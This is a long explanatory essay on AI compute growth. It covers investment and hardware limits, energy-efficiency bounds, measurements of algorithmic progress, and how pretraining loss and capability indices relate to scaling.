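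Sustaining fourfold growth after that point would require the whole industry to grow fourfold a year. Since each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, capital spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's world output in 2032. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

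The two companies may run out of room to grow sooner than in the illustration. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power this money buys is growing even faster.

A single training run has more room to grow than a company does. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity while it was under way. That share could grow at most 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. If current growth rates held, the share would double every year once runs stopped getting longer, and a single run would need all the world's AI chips by about 2031. Developers would stop well before that, since they need chips to serve the customers who pay for the training.

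### Power, chips, data and construction time

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade, given limits on power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays in moving information between chips during training. It found that this growth was technically possible, with power as the tightest limit and chip manufacturing next. *AI in 2030* also projects continued growth, to about 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models of 2025.

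| Projection | Largest training run in 2030 | Main risks to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Power, then chip manufacturing |
| *AI in 2030* | about 5 × 10^29 FLOP | Investor sentiment, regulation, supply of chips or power |
| Nesov, with funding flat after 2028 | about 10^29 FLOP | Money |

The highest projection is five times the lowest, a gap equal to one year of growth at the current rate. All three also require slower growth than the current fivefold a year. Starting from the nearly 10^27 FLOP reported for GPT-6 Astra, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year to reach the lowest projection by the end of 2030, and 4.3-fold a year to reach the highest. The large disagreements are about the years after 2030.

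**Power.** The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 a training run could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local supply, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if spread over distant sites, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, later projected that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centres today are approaching one gigawatt. JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of capacity between 2027 and 2031, so a 16-gigawatt run would use about a tenth of the new supply. It is harder to get that much power to one site, or to link many sites closely enough to train one model. Moody's notes that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects plan to generate their own electricity.

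**Chips.** The 2024 study found that two steps limited chip production: the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip, and the manufacture of its high-bandwidth memory. Memory is still scarce. According to Moody's, buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028.

So far, AI chips have taken over factory capacity that other products would have used. A commenter on Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. Once the spare capacity runs out, growth depends on new factories. The commenter guessed that chip production would then grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, for a combined doubling time of about 19 months. This estimate, based on factories instead of budgets, gives nearly the same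 slowdown as the spending-stops example.

**Data.** Larger models need more text. Nesov calculated that a model trained in 2026 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP could make good use of 400 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A model trained in 2028 with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The largest training sets developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion, and repeating a text more than about five times brings diminishing returns. The requirements are this high because Nesov assumed a design in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. Such models need less computation to reach a given quality, but about six times as much text per active weight.

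*AI in 2030* describes the shortage of text as manageable, because developers can also train on images, video and model-generated text. In reasoning training, for example, a model produces many attempted solutions and learns from the correct ones, so computation replaces human writing. Nesov doubted in 2025 that such training created new abilities. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that doubt less persuasive, although better pretraining probably also contributed to them.

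Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see the returns on one expansion before paying for the next must therefore wait longer each time. By this reasoning, a company on course for a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would not have one until about 2035.

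Some projects have moved much faster. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a gigawatt site now takes about 2.1 years. The lead-times article projected Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. That is still slower than the recent trend of doubling every seven months, which would take the largest site from 1.5 million now to about 6 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the doubling time for the largest data centre will lengthen to almost eleven months.

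### Physical limits

Better chips can't keep the growth going forever either, because computing uses energy. Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, states that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = Boltzmann's constant × absolute temperature × ln 2

At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

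Published estimates of how far current hardware is from this limit vary enormously, mainly because they measure different things. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) states that switching a modern logic gate typically releases 100,000 times the minimum. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to a million times for a gate, but 10^19 to 10^20 times for AI hardware as a whole. The larger figure includes the roughly trillion operations a model performs to produce one token. Better chips can't remove those operations, so the larger figure is of little use for estimating how far chips can improve.

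Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made a more useful estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to store a bit reliably, because heat would otherwise flip the bit at random. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors, and up to about 3,000 including the control circuits. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and it takes more when the wires are longer or the voltage is higher. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and combined thousands of random draws from those ranges.

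"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, so the limit at that precision is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation of uncertainty gives a range of 5 to 10 doublings. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, 7.7 doublings from the H100's release in 2022 would take 21 years, until about 2043.

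Energy efficiency will eventually limit price-performance as well. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys keeps growing 1.49-fold a year while energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, electricity will cost as much as the hardware after about 16 years. From then on, cheaper chips would help much less unless they also used less energy.

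A billion-fold increase takes 30 doublings, and more efficient conventional chips would provide only about 8 of them. The other 22 would have to come from using almost five million times as much energy. A training run a billion times larger than GPT-6 Astra's would take 10^36 FLOP. Even on chips at the estimated efficiency limit, the run would use as much electricity with 16-bit operations as the world now generates in about 30 years. With 4-bit operations throughout, it would use about two years' worth. Expanding the world's stock of AI chips a billion-fold would be harder still, because at the same efficiency limit for 16-bit operations, the chips would draw about two fifths as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

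Without more energy, a billion-fold increase in computing power would require each 16-bit operation to use only about 7 × 10^−22 joules, a quarter of the minimum for erasing a single bit. No computer that erases bits in the ordinary way can do that. Reversible computers could in principle, because they avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy they use. Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate and describe the approach as very hard to implement in digital chips.

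The human brain shows that large gains are possible without going that far. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is 30 to 3,000 times more energy-efficient than current AI hardware, or 5 to 12 doublings. The comparison is rough, since a brain doesn't perform floating-point operations. But even a 3,000-fold gain would provide less than half of the 30 doublings.

### What could keep the growth going

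People who expect the growth to continue base much of their case on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. *AI in 2030* argues that if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to pay for the projected training runs. Strong revenue would answer the worries about debt and probably prove the forecasts of flat spending wrong. But it can't sustain 3.5-fold annual growth for long, because at that rate AI investment would rise from 1 percent of world output to 10 percent in less than two years.

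Beyond that point, the world economy would have to grow much faster. Suppose AI raised world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to an unprecedented 30 percent, and AI investment kept a constant share of output. Spending would then grow 1.3-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so computing power would double about every 12.6 months and grow about 740-fold in ten years. This is far more than 54-fold, but still thousands of times less than the current trend implies.

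So far, most of AI's measured effect on economic growth comes from building the infrastructure. According to ANI's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* (2026), the bank UBS estimates that spending on AI infrastructure added about 0.75 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2026, but finds little clear evidence that AI has raised overall productivity.

New kinds of hardware could relax the limits on energy and efficiency. Computing has changed its basic technology several times, and the long-run improvement in computing power per dollar continued through each change. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* argues that new hardware would not overcome these limits, partly because some of it needs extreme cooling. Removing one joule of heat at 0.015 degrees above absolute zero takes at least 20,000 joules of work. This is a serious objection to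 machines that run at such temperatures, including many quantum computers, but it doesn't apply to reversible or optical chips that work at room temperature. Those chips would need new designs and factories, so they are unlikely to be ready in time to help if spending levels off in 2028.

Robots that build data centres and AI systems that plan them could shorten construction times, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. AI could also speed up research on chips and algorithms, which would change the doubling time. Neither would remove the limit on the labs' share of the world's chips, because a company that already uses most of the chips can grow only as fast as factories produce more.

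## Doing more with the same computing power

A developer who can't get more chips can still train a better model by using the existing ones more efficiently. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Better training data also reduces that amount, so the name is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer but still uses the term.

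### Measurements on images and text

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, as their fixed level. They retrained later systems from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 a system called EfficientNet needed a 44th of AlexNet's computation, which implies an efficiency doubling time of about 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

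The result depends on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. The pace also differs between tasks. For machine translation, the computation needed to reach a given quality fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

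Hernandez and Brown then combined efficiency with OpenAI's measurements of training compute. Between 2012 and 2018 the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew by

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

A developer using 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times AlexNet's computation to match the largest systems of 2018. That is about 22.8 doublings, of which 18.2 came from more computation and 4.6 from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate speculative and think it is probably too low, because their method counts progress only after some system has reached the chosen level of performance, which leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

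Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its number of weights N and its amount of training text D. In their version, both count for more each year:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

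Here t is the number of years since a base year, a and b are the rates at which models make better use of weights and text, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b. By this estimate, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7-fold a year.

Extending this trend over about a decade gave a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. But Ho and colleagues point out that the data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to ten-year gains of 340-fold to 110 million-fold. The conference version of the paper gives a wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

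### Gains that grow with scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by undoing past improvements and measuring how much more computation a small model then needed. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared modern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the leading type before 2017. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

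Larger models gained much more. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, and estimated three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The 352-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, and the 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training text. Both depend on scale, and only the 2.6-fold gain applies equally to small and large models. Multiplied together and spread over 2012 to 2023, the three gains imply a doubling time of about 11 months, while the 2.6-fold gain alone implies eight years.

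These models had at most 29 million weights, so the large factors depend on a long extrapolation. If the extrapolation is right, much of the apparent progress over time was an effect of growing computation. If developers keep using one modern method and only enlarge their training runs, by 4.1-fold a year, their efficiency appears to rise 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

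The same figures suggest what would happen if computation grew more slowly. They imply that efficiency relative to the LSTM rises with training compute raised to the power

ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35

If spending levelled off and only price-performance improved, by 49 percent a year, the apparent efficiency gain would fall from 63 percent a year to about 15 percent.

### Better models and cheaper copies

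*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over about 20 months, improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, doubling it roughly every seven months.

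These improvements contributed little to the best scores. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of leading models to training compute, which by their estimate grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That estimate is probably too high. Meta used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 2's 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. GPT-4.5 would therefore have needed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. But even if GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, training compute still grew about 600-fold, far more than 7.5-fold.

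The computation needed to match an older model has fallen much faster. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15 percent, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold during the study. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds yearly reductions of 16- to 60-fold, depending on how one averages the trends. It forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

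Part of this speed probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which avoids repeating computation already done for the larger models. The rates measure how quickly the computation needed for an existing ability falls, and are a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Mixing the two kinds of measurement helps explain why the range is so wide.

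### Patel and Han's experiment

None of these studies cleanly separates better algorithms from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued from experience that data accounts for a large part of the gains, but offered no detailed evidence. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea directly.

Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe captured the publicly known techniques of its time, such as network design and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on the whole web and use a trained classifier to select text that is likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained combinations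 of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

Patel and Han compared the models' scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the models had been trained on different text and comparing their losses would have been unfair. They repeated training runs with different random seeds because test scores are noisier than losses.

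At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and improvements in recipes over the same period reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since a model that added a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a doubling every 13 months, with data providing about two thirds of the doublings.

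The 3.7-fold gain fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements to the transformer since 2017 have been modest. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the largest single advance, the transformer itself. The 12-fold gain from data is more surprising, since Gundlach and colleagues had estimated that gain at threefold or less and left it out of their 3,360-fold total. The 22,000-fold estimate for language models is 6.5 times that total, and better data could account for some of the gap.

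The experiment is good evidence about small models built with public methods, but 10^19 FLOP is only about a hundred-millionth of the computation behind GPT-6 Astra. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. A large model would also have to be trained on a heavily filtered dataset dozens of times over, which works less well than training on a bigger, lower-quality one.

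Recipes probably matter more at large scale than the 3.7-fold gain suggests. Many improvements prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which makes large runs possible. An improvement that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from failing may show no benefit in an experiment small enough to succeed without it.

The experiment also didn't test text written by AI models or any form of post-training. If data turns out to drive progress at large scale, text written by models could become crucial, because developers can gain only a limited amount by filtering the same web pages more carefully.

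### Tenfold growth a year

The estimates so far imply very different growth rates.

| Source and period | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction, with growing scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
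| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part | Text prediction | 1.09-fold | 8 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2023–2024 | MMLU-Pro, shared progress | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | OLMES, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching an existing capability | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

A forecast of effective compute has to pick one of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, use 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency:

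1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which gives ten-billion-fold growth in a decade. They consider this rate conservative but add that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. The next table keeps the unrounded hardware and spending figures and changes only the algorithmic factor.

| Algorithmic factor per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
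|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 3.75-fold | 6.3 months | 550,000-fold |
| 1.5 (halved) | 5.6-fold | 4.8 months | 32 million-fold |
| 3 | 11.25-fold | 3.4 months | 32 billion-fold |
| 6 (doubled) | 22.5-fold | 2.7 months | 33 trillion-fold |

Halving or doubling the yearly factor changes the ten-year result by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Even rounding the yearly factor from 11.25 down to 10 cuts the result to about a third.

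A factor of three a year is a common assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one is based on text prediction, one on the prices of open models and one on a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Genewein and colleagues also cite Hernandez and Brown in support of threefold growth, but Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time is only 1.7-fold growth a year. Using 1.7 would lower the ten-year result to about 100 million-fold. Counting only the scale-independent gains would lower it to 1.3 million-fold.

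The estimate of hardware growth may also be too high. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds that sales of AI computing power now grow 2.5-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly algorithmic progress, Epoch's rate gives 7.5-fold growth a year, or about 560 million-fold in a decade.

*From AGI to ASI* also makes the more modest claim that, even without growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would together cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This claim is easier to defend than ten-billion-fold growth because it concerns existing abilities, for which the evidence of rapid cost reductions is strongest.

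### Whether the gains can compound for decades

Software for planning and scheduling problems is an encouraging precedent. Hernandez and Brown describe a set of 1,892 such problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held constant, a total speedup of several hundred thousand times. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold the software, so he had a reason to show large gains. Ho and colleagues cite a broader survey of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others stagnated.

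Many of the gains in AI can happen only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites removing duplicated web text and correcting the balance between model size and data. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Extending the average rate for another decade therefore assumes that researchers will find something about as important as the transformer, or a great many smaller improvements.

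AI developers may be finding such efficiency gains now. OpenAI attributes the rapid fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes believes that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI development. Neither source gives a new doubling time for efficiency, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of measurement.

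It is also unclear whether efficiency would keep improving if computing power stopped growing, and multiplying the two treats them as independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so progress eventually stops if computing power stops growing. It also points out that developers may have focused on methods for large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. With fixed computing power, they might instead find better methods for small runs, as academic groups already do. Past data can't settle this, because computing power grew throughout the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as only weak evidence against assuming past rates will continue.

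Training a model to a given level must take some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows how much. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the amount needed to match it fell threefold a year for 30 years, it would drop to about 100 billion operations, too few to adjust each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights even once. A threefold yearly decline must therefore end within a few decades. Progress at the frontier could last longer, because developers keep moving on to harder tasks, where their first methods usually leave plenty of room for improvement.

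## How more computing power turns into capability

To predict what a model trained with a billion times more effective compute could do, a forecaster needs a rule that relates compute to ability. The best-tested rule relates compute only to pretraining loss, and the returns diminish steeply.

### The scaling law

When researchers train a series of ever larger models, the loss follows a regular curve:

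loss = floor + k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and k and α are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which name a novelist will give the next character. The rest of the loss is reducible, and multiplying C by F multiplies the reducible loss by F^(−α).

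In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent α at about 0.05. At that value, a thousandfold increase in computation leaves 1,000^(−0.05), or 71 percent, of the reducible loss. Later estimates are larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted one exponent for the number of weights (0.34) and another for the amount of text (0.28). If a developer balances weights and text, these exponents combine to about 0.15. Epoch AI researchers refitted the data in 2024 and got a combined exponent of about 0.18.

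| Exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from 1,000 times the computation | From a billion times | Computation needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 65% | 1 million times |
| 0.15 | 65% | 96% | 100 times |
| 0.18 | 71% | 98% | 47 times |

The exponents are not fully comparable. Kaplan's 2020 formula had no floor, so it treated all of the loss as reducible, and fitting a curve that flattens towards a floor without including the floor gives a smaller exponent. The larger exponents apply only to the loss above the floor, so they imply less improvement in total loss than they seem to. With GPT-4's training compute of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.83, only 0.14 above its floor of 1.69. A billion times more compute would remove nearly all of that 0.14, which would reduce the total loss by 7 percent.

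If computation doubles every T months, the reducible loss halves every T/α months. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months, the loss takes 8.7 years to halve if the exponent α is 0.05 and 2.9 years if it is 0.15. Exponential growth in computation therefore produces an exponential decline in the reducible loss, but at a far slower pace.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A billion times more computation could still achieve a lot, because a small fall in loss can mean a large gain in capability. In OpenAI's figures, the loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics.

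Part of the explanation is that loss is an average per token, on a logarithmic scale. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, compared with 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76. These probabilities multiply over a long passage. For a passage of 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the real text a probability about three million (e^15) times higher than the model with a loss of 0.91 does.

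The average loss also doesn't show which predictions improved. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that appeared on the previous line. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, and a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1 percent to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, half a percent of GPT-4's total, although the model has learned to do something its predecessor almost never could.

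OpenAI acknowledges, however, that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss, since nearly everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

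The increase in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 depends heavily on the floor for the test text, which OpenAI doesn't know.

| Assumed floor | Increase needed if α = 0.05 | Increase needed if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.4 | 1,100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 560,000-fold | 82-fold |

A forecaster needs both numbers to estimate effective compute from a loss curve. According to OpenAI, as models approach the floor, progress in loss will appear to slow, but each small gain will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

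### The steep fall of 2026

Under the scaling law, if computation grows steadily, loss should fall by less each year. But METR analysed the 13 models on OpenAI's curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

The sevenfold acceleration looks more dramatic because loss fell unusually little during the comparison period, from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.902 for o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. OpenAI made most of its progress in those two years after pretraining. GPT-4.5, released two months before o3, had already reached 0.876, so OpenAI knew how to build a better base model but chose to use its computation elsewhere. Some of the acceleration probably comes from OpenAI resuming work it had put off.

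Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion of a measurement artefact but considers it possible, since OpenAI concedes that it held back only a small amount of text for the test. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 5 percent even if the model predicts the text equally well. For GPT-4, that rise would be about 0.045, more than half of the improvement over GPT-3.5. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress around 2024 and made the later fall in loss look more sudden, but it couldn't have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

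The choice of text may also distort the results. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code. A company that trains on more and better code will do well on such a test even if its models improve less at predicting other kinds of writing. OpenAI itself considers code prediction a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on different text.

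Evidence from other companies makes it less likely that the fall in loss is purely an artefact of OpenAI's test text. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on that text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has published its own loss curve, going back to the first Claude model in 2023. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the curve ends with three unreleased models, and the newest, from November 2026, shows a large fall in loss and a clear jump in capability over Claude Fable 5.2. A flaw in OpenAI's test text could not have caused a fall at Anthropic.

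### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic published its curve partly to show how much pretraining loss doesn't measure. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Kaplan points out that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code but doesn't affect pretraining loss.

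Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3's AECI score is 22 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the OpenAI models, yet it scores 12 points below o3.

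The same table contains evidence that pretraining matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 10 points higher. Both stages raise capability, so a forecaster who follows only one will sometimes be badly wrong. For example, a forecaster who followed only OpenAI's loss curve from 2023 to 2025 would have had reason to think that progress had almost stopped.

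OpenAI concedes in its post that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss, but the companies disagree about policy. OpenAI proposed loss as one basis for shared limits on development. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that it could push developers to use reinforcement learning even more heavily. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

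Reinforcement learning also uses computation, but the pretraining scaling law doesn't cover it, which is the difficulty for the doubling argument. A developer with ten times as many chips can split them between pretraining and reinforcement learning in many ways, and the gain in capability depends on the split.

### What "twice as capable" could mean

Test scores are the obvious candidate for a direct measure of capability, and researchers can predict some of them from the amount of computation used in training. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided that the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. Suppose a model scores 25 percent, and multiplying the budget by some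 factor halves the logarithm. Multiplying the budget by that factor three times raises the score to 50, 71 and then 84 percent. After reaching 50 percent, the score can't double again on any budget, because it approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around the ceiling by combining many tests of different difficulty. The method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

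score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Each equal increase in capability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If one increase triples the odds, three of them raise the score from 50 percent to 75, then 90, then 96 percent. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, so a model that was never given an easy test is placed on the same scale as one that was given only easy tests.

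The units and starting point of this scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed both and now gives it about 150. A model "twice as capable as GPT-5" would score 5.4 on the old scale and about 300 on the new one, which are different levels of ability. Even equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability only if the assumed S-shaped curve is right for every test.

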